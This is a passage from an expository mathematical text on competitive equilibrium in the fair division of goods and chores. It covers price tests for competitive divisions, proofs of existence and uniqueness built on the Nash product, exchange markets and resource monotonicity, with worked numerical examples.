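The balance of money now also restricts which problems have a solution. The chores can't pay out more than the sum of their limits, so an equilibrium requires

Σ_i B_i ≤ Σ_a c_a.

Garg and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient as well as necessary. If every agent has a budget of 1 and every chore has a limit of 1/2, there must be at least twice as many chores as agents. Ordinary equilibria have no such requirement, and limits too high to bind have no effect.

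Limits also affect rescaling. Because they are amounts of money, multiplying the prices and budgets by λ leaves the choices unchanged only if the limits are multiplied by λ too. If the budgets and limits stay fixed, higher prices can mean less work. In Murhekar's example, prices of 1/2 and 2 lead the agent to do all of the first chore and a quarter of the second, for a disutility of 2. Prices of 1 and 4 also give an equilibrium, but the agent does half of the first chore and an eighth of the second, for a disutility of 1. Both equilibria leave some work undone, so neither is a division in the usual sense. Garg and colleagues start from these equilibria and then assign every chore in full.

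### Markets where some agents spend and others earn

Spending must also equal earnings when the people who want the work done pay for it from their own budgets. *Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies through the Lens of Goods and Chores* (Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues, 2026) models freelance platforms such as Upwork this way. Users have budgets B_i and treat tasks as goods, while workers have earning requirements E_j and treat the same tasks as chores. The amount of each task isn't fixed in advance, but in equilibrium the amount users buy equals the amount workers do.

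If X_a is that amount for task a, then

Σ_i B_i = Σ_a p_a X_a = Σ_j E_j.

The outer two totals are given in the problem, so prices cannot make them equal. If the users have 2 to spend and the workers need to earn 3, there is no equilibrium. Chaudhury and colleagues therefore assume that the two totals are equal, and prove that an equilibrium exists if each task is useful to some user, each user values some task, and every worker dislikes every task.

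The price sum, on the other hand, is no longer tied to the budgets. If some prices give an equilibrium, doubling them gives another, in which the same money buys half as much of each task. In an example from the paper, there are two users with budgets of 1, two workers who must each earn 1, and three tasks. The users' values are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), and the workers' disutilities are (1, 2025, 1) and (2025, 1, 2025). Prices of 1, 0.5 and 1 give an equilibrium. Here it is with two of its multiples:

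| Prices | Amounts of the tasks | Utility of each user | Disutility of workers 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 1.25, 5, 1.25 | 5 | 2.5 and 5 |
| 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.5, 2, 0.5 | 2 | 1 and 2 |
| 2, 1, 2 | 0.25, 1, 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 and 1 |

Fixed budgets are thus not enough to set the scale, so Chaudhury and colleagues make the prices add up to 1, as in the first row. This is harmless when the aim is to find an equilibrium, because all the others in the table are multiples of it. But it favors the users, who do best in the first row, over the workers, who do best in the last. All three outcomes are efficient, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one price level to another.

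## Checking whether a proposed division is competitive

A proposed division usually comes without prices. For example, flatmates may have agreed who does which chores and want to know whether their plan is competitive. Bogomolnaia and colleagues give a test that uses only the division and the agents' values and also produces the prices.

1. Work out each agent's total utility U_i, or total disutility D_i if the items are bads. If any total is zero, the division fails.
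2. For goods, divide each agent's values by that agent's total to get the ratios u_ia/U_i. Everyone who receives some of item a must have the highest ratio for a. For bads, use d_ia/D_i, and everyone who takes some of a must have the lowest ratio. Ties are fine.
3. Set the price of a to the ratio of the agents who receive it.
4. Confirm that each agent's share costs, or earns, exactly 1.

The ratio d_ia/D_i is agent i's disutility from one unit of chore a divided by their total disutility from the chores they are assigned. Each chore must therefore go to an agent for whom this ratio is smallest.

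The four divisions below are for the running example with bads, where agent 1's disutilities are (1, 2) and agent 2's are (2, 1). Agent 1's ratio comes first in each pair.

| Division | D_1 and D_2 | Ratios for a | Ratios for b | Prices of a and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 does a, agent 2 does b | 1 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Agent 1 does 3/4 of a, agent 2 does the rest | 3/4 and 3/2 | 4/3 and 4/3 | 8/3 and 2/3 | 4/3 and 2/3 |
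| Agent 2 does 3/4 of b, agent 1 does the rest | 3/2 and 3/4 | 2/3 and 8/3 | 4/3 and 4/3 | 2/3 and 4/3 |
| Equal split | 3/2 and 3/2 | 2/3 and 4/3 | 4/3 and 2/3 | Fails |

The first three divisions pass, so bads can have several equilibria. When the disutilities are 3/4 and 3/2, for example, agent 1 earns 3/4 × 4/3 = 1, and agent 2 earns 1/4 × 4/3 + 2/3 = 1. The equal split fails because agent 2 does half of bad a with a ratio of 4/3, while agent 1's ratio for it is 2/3. It also fails on bad b, with the agents' roles reversed.

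If the items are goods, giving b to agent 1 and a to agent 2 passes. Both utilities are 2, and each agent has a ratio of 1 for the good they receive and 1/2 for the other. The lopsided split, in which agent 1 has half of b and agent 2 has everything else, is efficient but fails because agent 2 receives all of a with a ratio of 2/2.5 = 0.8, while agent 1 has a higher ratio for a, 1/1 = 1.

### Why the test works

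Suppose a division of bads passes, and let p_a be the lowest ratio for a. Then d_ia ≥ D_i p_a for every agent and every bad, with equality if the agent takes some of a. For any bundle y, adding up over the bads gives

Σ_a d_ia y_a ≥ D_i Σ_a p_a y_a.

A bundle's disutility to agent i is at least D_i times what the bundle earns. The two are equal for the agent's own share, so D_i = D_i Σ_a p_a z_ia and the share earns exactly 1. Any other bundle that earns at least 1 has a disutility of at least D_i, so the agent has no better choice and the division is competitive. The prices add up to n because everyone earns 1. A harmless bad has a lowest ratio of zero, so its price is zero, as the definition for bads requires.

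The last step of the procedure therefore cannot fail if the earlier steps are correct, but it is still worth doing because it catches arithmetic mistakes.

Conversely, suppose a division of bads is competitive at prices p. Each agent i earns exactly 1 from the bads with the lowest disutility per unit of pay, so that lowest value is D_i. Therefore d_ia/p_a ≥ D_i for every bad a with a positive price, with equality if agent i takes some of a. Rearranging gives d_ia/D_i ≥ p_a, with equality for the same agents, so everyone who takes some of a has the lowest ratio d_ia/D_i. If the price is zero, only agents who don't mind the bad take it, since anyone else could drop it without losing pay. Their ratio is zero, which is again the lowest.

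The proof for goods is the same with the inequalities reversed. Because u_ia ≤ U_i p_a, a bundle's utility is at most U_i times its cost.

This argument also shows that only one set of prices can support a given competitive division, because p_a must equal the ratio for any agent who receives a.

The test is stricter than requiring efficiency and freedom from envy. Suppose agent 1 does 0.9 of a, and agent 2 does the remaining 0.1 and all of b. Their disutilities are 0.9 and 1.2, the division is efficient, and neither agent would swap. But the division fails the test because agent 2 does some of a even though its ratio for a is 2/1.2, or about 1.67, while agent 1's is only about 1.11.

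Brânzei and Sandomirskiy prove that every efficient division of chores in which everyone has a positive disutility is competitive for some set of earning requirements. Here the requirements are 1.2 for agent 1 and 0.8 for agent 2, with prices of 4/3 and 2/3. This division would suit flatmates who had agreed that agent 1 should have 1.5 times agent 2's duty. The test for unequal requirements B_i compares B_i d_ia/D_i instead of d_ia/D_i.

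### Two shortcuts

The sum of the lowest ratios shows whether a division of bads passes. Each agent's ratios, weighted by their shares, add up to 1, so

n = Σ_a Σ_i (d_ia/D_i) z_ia ≥ Σ_a min_i (d_ia/D_i).

The inner sum averages the ratios of the agents who take a, so it equals the lowest ratio only if all of them have that ratio. The lowest ratios therefore add up to n if the division passes and to less than n if it fails. For the equal split, they add up to 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. For the division with disutilities of 0.9 and 1.2, they add up to about 1.11 + 0.83 = 1.94, just under the 2 needed to pass. For goods, the highest ratios add up to n or more.

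Brânzei and Sandomirskiy show that a division of chores is competitive if and only if it minimizes a weighted sum of disutilities, where agent i's weight is B_i/D_i. With equal budgets, this means that no other division would reduce the agents' average load, with each load measured as a fraction of that agent's current load. The equal split fails this test because switching to one chore each would cut both loads by a third. Because the weights depend on the division being tested, the condition is useful for checking a division but does not provide a way to find one.

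With two agents, a single comparison per item is enough. Agent 1 may take a bad only if d_1a/d_2a is at most D_1/D_2, and agent 2 only if it is at least D_1/D_2. They can share a bad only if the two numbers are equal. (For goods, the directions are reversed.) Bogomolnaia and colleagues give an example with six chores:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 17 |
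| Agent 2 | 17 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| d_1a/d_2a | 1/17 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 2 | 8 | 17 |

If agent 1 does a and b and agent 2 does the rest, the disutilities are 2 and 8, so D_1/D_2 is 1/4. Agent 1's chores have ratios of at most 1/8 and agent 2's have ratios of at least 1/2, so the division passes. The prices are 1/2 each for a, b and c, 1/4 for d, and 1/8 each for e and f.

### What a passing division guarantees

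The fairness guarantees follow directly from the proof's inequality that a bundle's disutility to agent i is at least D_i times its earnings.

Another agent's share earns 1, so its disutility to agent i is at least D_i. Nobody therefore envies anyone. A bundle with 1/n of every bad earns n/n = 1, so its disutility is also at least D_i, and nobody does worse than their fair share.

Groups have a similar guarantee. If s of the agents leave with s/n of every bad and divide it among themselves, they cannot make any of them better off without making another worse off. If they could, each member's new disutility would be at most D_i, so each would earn at most 1, and a member who was better off would earn less than 1. Together they would earn less than s, but the total payment for their part of the bads is s/n × n = s. If the group contains everyone, the same argument proves that the division is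 efficient.

For goods, each member would need a share costing at least 1, and a member who was better off would need one costing more than 1. Together these shares would cost more than s, but the group's part costs exactly s.

For collections that may mix goods and bads, Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that no group can make all its members better off by taking its equal share of the items and dividing it among themselves. The stronger guarantee, that no group can make some members better off without making others worse off, can fail in such collections. In their example, agents 1 and 2 like an item and agent 3 dislikes it, so the competitive division gives half to each of agents 1 and 2. Agents 1 and 3 could take their two-thirds share of the item and give it all to agent 1, which would help agent 1 without hurting agent 3.

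### Agents who gain nothing

A competitive division can give all the gains from trade to one agent. In the running example, the competitive division with disutilities 3/4 and 3/2 halves agent 1's disutility relative to an equal split but leaves agent 2 no better off. Bogomolnaia and colleagues count this as a weakness of the equal-budget rule. The rival rule, which makes everyone indifferent between their share and the same fraction of the whole pile, makes everyone better off than under an equal split whenever that split is inefficient.

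The gap can be much wider. In the example with six chores, another competitive division has agent 1 do a, b, c, d, e and 1/34 of f, while agent 2 does the rest of f. Each agent's fair share is 16.5. Agent 1's disutility is exactly 16.5, and agent 2's is 33/34, or about 0.97.

An agent gets exactly their fair share if and only if nobody has a lower ratio for any bad. Agent i's ratios over all the bads add up to the disutility of the whole pile divided by D_i. This sum is at least n, the sum of the lowest ratios, and equals n exactly when agent i has the lowest ratio for every bad. Anyone who does part of every chore, like agent 1 in the example, meets this condition. The same is true for goods, with the highest ratios in place of the lowest.

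Sometimes the group guarantee forces this outcome. Bogomolnaia and colleagues illustrate this with goods. In the version with three agents and two goods, agent 1 wants only a, agent 2 wants only b, and agent 3 values both equally:

| | Value of a | Value of b | Competitive share | Utility | Fair share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 of a | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 of b | 2/3 | 1/3 |
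| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 of each | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Each good costs 3/2. Agents 1 and 2 get twice their fair share, and agent 3 gains nothing. But agents 1 and 2 could leave with two thirds of each good between them and swap, reaching a utility of 2/3 each without agent 3. Taking something from both of them to reward agent 3 would give them a reason to leave.

The rival rule gives agent 3 half of each good, and agents 1 and 2 each half of the one good they want. Bogomolnaia and colleagues think this is too generous to agent 3, who gets more than a third of every good. This can't happen with equal budgets, because more than 1/n of every good would cost more than an agent's budget of 1, where n is the number of agents.

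### Why few items need sharing

We can see why n + m − 1 positive shares are always enough by linking each agent to every item they receive some of. If two flatmates share both the dishes and the laundry, the links form a cycle from the first flatmate to the dishes, to the second flatmate, to the laundry and back to the first flatmate. Cycles can also include more agents and items.

Prices make it easy to remove a cycle from a competitive division. Going round the cycle in one direction, each agent earns t more from the next item and t less from the previous one. Each agent's total earnings stay the same, and so does their disutility, because all of an agent's items have the same disutility per unit of pay. For each item a on the cycle, one agent does t/p_a more and another does t/p_a less, so the item is still fully handed out. Increasing t until someone's share of an item reaches zero removes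 a link and breaks the cycle. No new links appear, so repeating the process eventually removes every cycle. (An item with a price of zero can first go entirely to one agent who receives some of it, which leaves it with a single link.) The same steps work for goods, with spending in place of earnings.

The limit on the number of shares comes from counting links between n + m points, one for each agent and one for each item. The points start out separate, and each link that doesn't complete a cycle joins two separate groups of points. This can happen at most n + m − 1 times before all the points are connected.

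For example, suppose both agents have disutilities of 1 for a and 2 for b. The equal split passes the check at prices of 2/3 and 4/3, and all four shares are positive. Each agent earns 1/3 from a and 2/3 from b. Now let agent 1 earn 1/3 more from a and 1/3 less from b, and let agent 2 do the reverse. Agent 1 then does all of a and a quarter of b, and agent 2 does three quarters of b. Each agent's total disutility is still 1.5, but only three shares are positive.

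Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove the result for all efficient divisions, without using prices. If the links in an efficient division form a cycle, no trade around it can help every agent on it, so their values for its items must satisfy an exact equation. With two agents and two items, the equation is d_1a/d_1b = d_2a/d_2b. Almost all values satisfy no such equation, so efficient divisions have no cycles to remove, and only one division produces any given efficient set of totals.

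### Checking totals or prices alone

A proposal that gives only each agent's total disutility can still be checked, because Brânzei and Sandomirskiy show that if one division with those totals is competitive, every division with the same totals is too. At the competitive prices, an agent can earn at most 1 from a new share with the same disutility. The n agents together earn n, so each earns exactly 1, and the new share is still a best choice. If two agents divide four identical chores, all six ways of giving them two chores each are competitive, and so is splitting every chore in half.

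The first step in checking the disutility totals D_i for bads that everyone dislikes is to set each chore's price to the lowest ratio d_ia/D_i across agents and confirm that the prices add up to n. The second is to test whether every agent can earn 1 using only the chores for which they have the lowest ratio, without any chore paying out more than its price. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy treat this test as a maximum-flow problem, in which money flows from agents to chores, and standard algorithms solve it quickly. If the flow reaches n, each agent's share of a chore is their earnings from it divided by its price.

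Both checks are necessary. In the running example, totals of 0.8 and 4/3 give prices of 1.25 and 0.75, which add up to 2. But agent 2 has the lowest ratio only for b, which pays 0.75, so agent 2 cannot earn 1. No division produces these totals, because agent 2's disutility must be at least 1.4 if agent 1's is 0.8.

If a proposal gives only prices, Kroer and colleagues find each agent's best-paying chores and solve a similar problem to recover the shares. All these checks are fast, even for large groups. But *Competitive Equilibrium for Linear Chores is CLS-complete* proves that finding an equilibrium for bads is as hard as any problem in CLS, a class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

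## Proving that an equilibrium exists for goods

For goods, a division with the largest possible Nash product always exists, and it always passes the test for a competitive division. Eisenberg and Gale proved the racetrack version in 1959. The proof below is for linear utility and assumes that every agent values at least one good. It leaves out goods that nobody values, since anyone can take those at a price of zero.

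### From the largest product to prices

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so a division has the largest Nash product exactly when it maximizes

Σ_i log U_i.

The Nash product has a maximum because it is a continuous function of the shares and the set of possible divisions is closed and bounded. The set is bounded because every share is between 0 and 1, and closed because the limit of any convergent sequence of divisions is also a division. The equal split gives each agent i a positive utility of (1/n) Σ_a u_ia, so the maximum product is also positive. Every agent's utility is therefore positive at the maximum, and the logarithms are well defined.

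Now suppose that agent i receives some of good a at the maximum, and move a small amount ε of it to agent j. The sum of logarithms changes by

log(1 + ε u_ja/U_j) + log(1 − ε u_ia/U_i) ≈ ε (u_ja/U_j − u_ia/U_i).

If the last bracket were positive, a small enough transfer would increase the sum, which is impossible at a maximum. So u_ia/U_i is at least as high as u_ja/U_j for every other agent j. Everyone who receives some of a has the highest ratio for it, and we can set the price to

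p_a = max_j u_ja/U_j.

At these prices, agent i's share costs

Σ_a p_a z_ia = Σ_a (u_ia/U_i) z_ia = U_i/U_i = 1.

The first equality holds because p_a equals u_ia/U_i for every good that agent i receives. Everyone spends 1, so the prices add up to n. Only agents with the highest ratio for a good receive it, so the division passes the test and is competitive.

Agents spend equal amounts because the logarithm has slope 1/U_i at U_i, even though the maximization problem contains no budgets and no condition on the prices. If we maximized the sum of utilities instead, the same steps would give p_a = max_j u_ja, and agent i would spend U_i. That division would be efficient, but an agent who reported larger utilities would have a larger budget. To give agents different budgets B_i, Bogomolnaia and colleagues maximize the product of U_i^{B_i}, or equivalently Σ_i B_i log U_i. Agent i then spends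 exactly B_i.

The price p_a is also the rate at which the maximum sum of logarithms grows as the amount of a increases. A companion problem uses only prices, and standard methods solve both problems quickly.

### An example with a shared good

Suppose agent 1 values a at 6 and b at 1, and agent 2 values a at 3 and b at 2. Agent 1 would give up to six units of b for a unit of a, and agent 2 only one and a half, so it makes sense to start by giving b to agent 2 and most of a to agent 1. If agent 1 gets a fraction x of a and agent 2 gets the rest, agent 1's utility is 6x and agent 2's is 3(1 − x) + 2 = 5 − 3x.

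| Agent 1's share of a | U_1 and U_2 | Nash product | Ratios for a, u_1a/U_1 and u_2a/U_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 4 and 3 | 12 | 1.5 and 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 and 2.5 | 12.5 | 1.2 and 1.2 |
| 1 | 6 and 2 | 12 | 1 and 1.5 |

The agent with the higher ratio for a should get more of it, which is agent 1 in the first row and agent 2 in the last. The product is 6x(5 − 3x), whose slope, 30 − 36x, is zero at x = 5/6. Giving agent 1 all of a and some of b would reduce the product below 12.

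The price of a is 6/5, which is both agents' ratio for a. The price of b is agent 2's ratio, 2/2.5 = 4/5, which is higher than agent 1's 1/5. Agent 1 spends 5/6 × 6/5 = 1. Agent 2 spends 1/6 × 6/5 = 1/5 on a and 4/5 on b. The fair shares are 3.5 and 2.5. Agent 2 receives some of both goods and has utility 2.5, so it gains nothing over an equal split.

In the running example, with values (1, 2) and (2, 1), agent 1 gets all of b and agent 2 gets all of a. Both utilities are 2, and any transfer would lower the Nash product of 4. Agent 1's value for a could rise from 1 to 2 without changing the division or the prices. In the example with a shared good, agent 2 buys both goods, so the ratio of the prices must equal the ratio of agent 2's values, 3 to 2. Even a slight change in agent 2's value for a would change the prices.

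### Every competitive division has the largest product

So far, we know that maximizing the product gives a competitive division. To show that there are no others, start from any competitive division, with utilities U_i and prices p_a, and compare it with an arbitrary division that gives utilities U'_i. Let c_i be the cost of agent i's share in the second division at the prices of the first. A bundle's utility is at most U_i times its cost, so U'_i ≤ c_i U_i. Multiplying over all the agents gives

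Π_i (U'_i/U_i) ≤ Π_i c_i ≤ ((1/n) Σ_i c_i)^n = 1.

The second inequality holds because the geometric mean of non-negative numbers is never higher than their arithmetic mean. The final equality holds because one unit of everything is also allocated in the second division, so the costs add up to the sum of the prices, which is n.

In the last row of the table, for example, agent 1 gets all of a, which costs 6/5, and agent 2 gets all of b, which costs 4/5. Agent 1's utility rises by a fifth, from 5 to 6, and agent 2's falls by a fifth, from 2.5 to 2. The product of their utilities is multiplied by 6/5 × 4/5 = 24/25, going from 12.5 to 12.

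For bads, the first inequality reverses, because a share's disutility is at least c_i D_i. The product of the disutilities is then at least Π_i c_i times Π_i D_i. The second inequality keeps its direction, because the geometric mean is still at most the arithmetic mean, so Π_i c_i is at most 1. Together, these bounds don't show whether the product of the disutilities is larger or smaller than Π_i D_i, so existence for bads needs another argument.

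### What is unique and what is not

The same calculation proves that the utilities are unique. If the second division also had the largest product, both inequalities would be equalities. The geometric and arithmetic means are equal only when all the numbers are equal, so every c_i would be 1. Each U'_i would then be at most U_i, and since the products are equal, each U'_i would equal U_i.

All competitive divisions of a given collection of goods also have the same prices, because the price of good a is max_j u_ja/U_j, which depends only on the values and the unique utilities.

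The division itself may not be unique. For example, if both agents value a at 1 and b at 2, they could split both goods equally, or agent 1 could take all of a and a quarter of b. Such ties are rare, as they are with bads.

Existence and uniqueness of the utilities extend beyond linear utility. In *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove the theorem for continuous, concave utilities for which doubling a share doubles its utility. Concave means that mixing two shares is never worse than the corresponding average of their utilities. Their proof first finds prices at which no list of shares with the same total cost has a larger Nash product, whether or not there are enough goods to provide it. To prove that everyone spends the same, they suppose that two agents spend different amounts, β_i and β_j, and rescale both shares to cost the average. The total cost doesn't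 change, but the product grows by a factor of

(β_i + β_j)²/(4 β_i β_j),

which is greater than 1 whenever the two amounts differ. If they were 1 and 3, for example, the product would grow by a third.

In this wider class, the prices may no longer be unique. Suppose two agents each have a utility equal to the smaller of their quantities of a and b. If there is one unit of each good, both agents take half of each at any prices that add up to 2.

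If doubling a share doesn't double its utility, even the utilities can differ between equilibria. Toda and Walsh (2024), in *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium*, give an example with two agents who start with equal amounts of two goods and gradually get their fill of each. For one unit of each good, we can write agent 1's utility as 0.1 f(z_1a) + 0.9 f(z_1b) and agent 2's as 0.9 f(z_2a) + 0.1 f(z_2b), where f(x) = x − x²/2. Both agents have a budget of 1, but there are three equilibria:

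| Prices of a and b | Agent 1's share of a and b | Agent 2's share of a and b | Utilities of agents 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.10 and 0.90 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.455 and 0.455 |
| 0.47 and 1.53 | 0.02 and 0.65 | 0.98 and 0.35 | 0.396 and 0.479 |
| 1.53 and 0.47 | 0.35 and 0.98 | 0.65 and 0.02 | 0.479 and 0.396 |

Only the first has the largest Nash product. The direct argument fails because an agent who can afford c_i times as much may now gain more or less than c_i times the utility. If f were the logarithm, only prices of 1 and 1 would give an equilibrium.

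Doubling isn't necessary for uniqueness, however. Toda and Walsh cite a 1978 result by Mitjushin and Polterovich that if agents each start with a fixed fraction of the whole pile, the equilibrium is unique when the curvature of utility, −x f''(x)/f'(x), is below 4 everywhere. In the example the curvature is x/(1 − x), which reaches 9 at a share of 0.9.

### When agents bring their own goods

An equilibrium may fail to exist if agents trade goods they already own instead of spending play money. Suppose agent 1 owns all of a and half of b but wants only a, while agent 2 owns the other half of b and wants only b. Good a must have a positive price, or agent 1 would want an unlimited amount of it. If b also has a positive price, agent 1 will sell its half of b and try to buy more of a than exists. If b is free, agent 2 will want an unlimited amount of it, so no prices give an equilibrium. If each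 agent instead has a budget of 1 in play money, there is an equilibrium in which each good costs 1, agent 1 buys a and agent 2 buys b.

Economists call this kind of economy an exchange market. Devanur, Garg and Végh (2013), in *A Rational Convex Program for Linear Arrow-Debreu Markets*, credit David Gale with two conditions under which an equilibrium exists when utilities are linear. His 1957 condition is sufficient, and his weaker 1976 condition is necessary and sufficient. The 1976 condition rules out any group of agents that owns the whole supply of every good its members value and also owns a good that none of them values. In the example, agent 1 alone is such a group.

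Devanur and colleagues restate the condition for markets in which each agent owns one good, a form to which they can reduce every other case. In their version, an arrow runs from one agent to another if the first values the second's good, and from an agent to themselves if they value their own. An equilibrium with positive prices exists if and only if every agent lies on a loop of arrows. To see why this is necessary, suppose agent k is on no loop, and let T be everyone reachable from k by following arrows. Agent k and the members of T spend all their income on goods owned by T. Their income is the total price of those goods plus the price of k's good, so k's good must have a price of zero. But somebody values k's good and would want an unlimited amount of it at that price. The condition is easy to check even in large markets, according to *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Linear Exchange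 Markets* (2018).

Equal ownership always satisfies Gale's condition. If each of the n agents owns 1/n of every good, no group smaller than the whole owns all of any good, so every smaller group values some good that it owns only in part. The whole group owns every good, but it also values every good, since we left out those that nobody wants. Everyone then has the same income, which we can set to 1 by rescaling the prices. Toda and Walsh explain that the weights in the sum of logarithms are also known in advance under any other fixed division of ownership, because each agent's share of the income doesn't depend on prices. For example, an agent who owns 60% of every good always has 60% of the income.

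In other exchange markets the weights depend on the prices. *Proportional Dynamics in Exchange Economies* (2019) takes an equilibrium of such a market and treats each agent's income at its prices as a fixed budget. The same prices and division are then an equilibrium for those budgets, so the division maximizes the sum of logarithms weighted by income. This describes an equilibrium but doesn't prove that one exists, because we can't know the weights before finding the prices. Devanur and colleagues instead choose prices and payments together in a single minimization problem, which has a solution exactly when Gale's condition holds.

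With linear utility, an agent gets the same utility in every equilibrium of an exchange market, as Gale proved in 1976. The prices can vary, even after we fix their sum. In the running example, suppose agent 1 already owns b and agent 2 already owns a. Each has the good they prefer, and neither wants to trade as long as neither price is more than twice the other. If the prices add up to 2, the price of a can be anything from 2/3 to 4/3. *Proportional Dynamics in Exchange Economies* shows that the price ratios are unique if the purchases link all the agents and goods into one group. Here there are two groups, and each agent buys back their own good at any of these prices. With equal budgets, each agent must spend 1, so both prices must be 1.

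### Changes in values and supplies

The competitive utilities of goods vary continuously with the agents' values and with the supplies, a result that Bogomolnaia and colleagues credit to Megiddo and Vazirani. This follows from the uniqueness of the competitive utilities. Suppose the values converge to a limit in which every agent still values something, and take a competitive division for each set of values in the sequence. Because the Nash product is continuous, any limit point of these divisions has the largest Nash product for the limiting values. All divisions with the largest product give the same utilities, so the competitive utilities converge to those.

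The shares can still jump when an agent's values change slightly. When both agents value the goods at (1, 2), many divisions are competitive. If agent 1's value for b is slightly above 2, agent 1 gets three quarters of b and none of a. If it is slightly below 2, agent 1 gets all of a and about a quarter of b. Both agents' utilities stay close to 1.5.

Adding more of a good, or a new good, never lowers anyone's utility. Economists call this property resource monotonicity. Bogomolnaia and colleagues illustrate it with three agents who divide a, b and c and then discover a fourth good, d:

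| | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Value of d | Utility before | Utility after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Price before | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | | |
| Price after | 1 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 | | |

Agents 2 and 3 split good d and keep the goods they had. Agent 1, who has no use for d, loses nothing. The rival rule does worse here because it compares each share with the whole pile. Adding d makes the pile more valuable to agents 2 and 3, so the rule gives them a little of good a to compensate, and agent 1's utility falls to about 2.8.

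No old price goes up in this example, and none ever does when the supply of goods grows. Suppose some did, and consider the goods whose prices rose by the largest factor. Let k be the number of agents who buy any of them at the new prices. At the old prices, these goods were better value for those k agents than any other good, so the agents spent their whole budgets on them and the old supply sold for at least k. At the new prices only these k agents buy them, so the new supply sells for at most k. But there is at least as much of each good as before, at a higher price, so the new supply must sell for more than the old, which is a contradiction. (For a new good, the old supply is zero and the old price is the lowest at which nobody would gain by buying it.) An agent's utility is the highest of the ratios u_ia/p_a, so it cannot fall when no price rises.

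Bogomolnaia and colleagues say that Sziklai and Segal-Halevi also used falling prices to prove the result for dividing a cake. In their own proof, Bogomolnaia and colleagues increase the supplies gradually. As long as the pattern of who receives what stays the same, the utilities of agents connected by shared goods keep fixed ratios, so they all rise together or all stay the same. There are only finitely many patterns, and by continuity the utilities don't jump when the pattern changes.

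Resource monotonicity can fail for some utilities that the Eisenberg–Gale theorem covers, such as those of agents who need goods in fixed proportions. Suppose two bakers each have a budget of 1 and share 3 units of flour and 3 units of eggs. A batch of baker 1's recipe takes 2 units of flour and 1 of eggs, while baker 2's takes 1 of flour and 2 of eggs. In equilibrium, flour and eggs each cost 1/3 per unit, and each baker makes one batch. If the supply of eggs rises to 3.75, eggs become free and the price of flour doubles to 2/3. Each baker then buys 1.5 units of flour, which is enough for 1.5 batches of baker 2's recipe but only 0.75 of baker 1's, so the extra eggs leave baker 1 worse off.

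Changing the rule wouldn't solve this. Bogomolnaia and colleagues cite an earlier result that, when such preferences are allowed, no efficient rule can both guarantee everyone their fair share and ensure that extra goods never hurt anyone, even with two agents and two goods.

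## Proving existence for bads from the efficient frontier

A competitive division of goods maximizes the product of the utilities. Bogomolnaia and colleagues note that minimizing the product of the disutilities does not give a competitive division of bads. The smallest possible product is zero, which is reached whenever one agent does nothing. That agent earns nothing, but an equilibrium requires everyone to earn 1.

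Requiring every disutility to be positive doesn't help, because the product can still come as close to zero as we like. Chaudhury and colleagues work with the logarithm of the product, which falls without limit as any agent's disutility approaches zero, and they call the profiles where this happens poles. *Polynomial Time Algorithms to Find an Approximate Competitive Equilibrium for Chores* (Boodaghians, Ray Chaudhury and Mehta, 2021) points out that if we set a minimum disutility for each agent, the smallest product may not give an equilibrium. In the running example, with disutilities of (1, 2) and (2, 1), suppose nobody's disutility may be below 0.1. The product is then smallest when, say, agent 1 does a tenth of a, the chore they mind less, and agent 2 does the rest, which gives disutilities of 0.1 and 2.8. Agent 2 does both chores, so a must pay twice as much as b, and at prices of 4/3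 and 2/3 agent 1 earns about 0.13 and agent 2 about 1.87.

Maximizing the product over all divisions fails too, because it rewards waste. In the running example, the largest product is 4, when each agent does the chore they mind more. Brânzei and Sandomirskiy conclude that neither the overall minimum nor the overall maximum is competitive. (The exception is a group whose members all have proportional disutilities, since no division is wasteful there.)

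The solution that Bogomolnaia and colleagues found is to maximize the product over the efficient frontier only, which leaves out the wasteful divisions.

### The set of feasible profiles

With two agents, we can plot each division as a point (D_1, D_2). The running example has four ways to assign whole chores. If agent 2 does everything, the point is (0, 3), and if agent 1 does everything, it is (3, 0). If each agent does the chore they mind less, it is (1, 1), and if they swap, it is (2, 2). Splitting chores gives all the points of the four-sided figure with these corners. The efficient frontier is the lower left part of its boundary, made up of the line segments from (0, 3) to (1, 1) and from (1, 1) to (3, 0).

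The proof uses a larger set, F, which contains every profile that is at least as bad for everyone as some feasible profile. For example, no division gives (3, 1), but F contains it because (1, 1) is feasible. F has the same efficient frontier as the feasible set. It is also closed and convex, and it contains every profile whose total is at least M, the highest disutility that any agent has for the whole pile. If the entries D_i of such a profile add up to S, each agent i can do a fraction D_i/S of every bad. Agent i's disutility is then at most M D_i/S, which is no more than D_i.

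### The largest product on the frontier

Let K(τ) be the set of non-negative profiles whose product is at least τ. With two agents, this is the region on and above a hyperbola. A profile whose product is at least (M/n)^n has a total of at least M, because the arithmetic mean is never lower than the geometric mean. So if τ = (M/n)^n, K(τ) is inside F.

Lowering τ moves the surface towards the origin. Let τ* be the smallest value for which K(τ) is still inside F. This value is positive. Each unit of bad a causes a disutility of at least min_i d_ia, whoever does it, so the total disutility in any division is at least L = Σ_a min_i d_ia. L is positive because everyone dislikes at least one of the bads in common. A profile in which every entry is slightly below L/n is therefore outside F, so τ* is at least (L/n)^n. In the running example, L is 2 and M is 3, so τ* is between 1 and 2.25.

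At τ*, the surface touches the boundary of F at some profile D*. The point of contact can't recede to infinity, because profiles with high totals are well inside F. The entries of D* are all positive, since their product is τ*.

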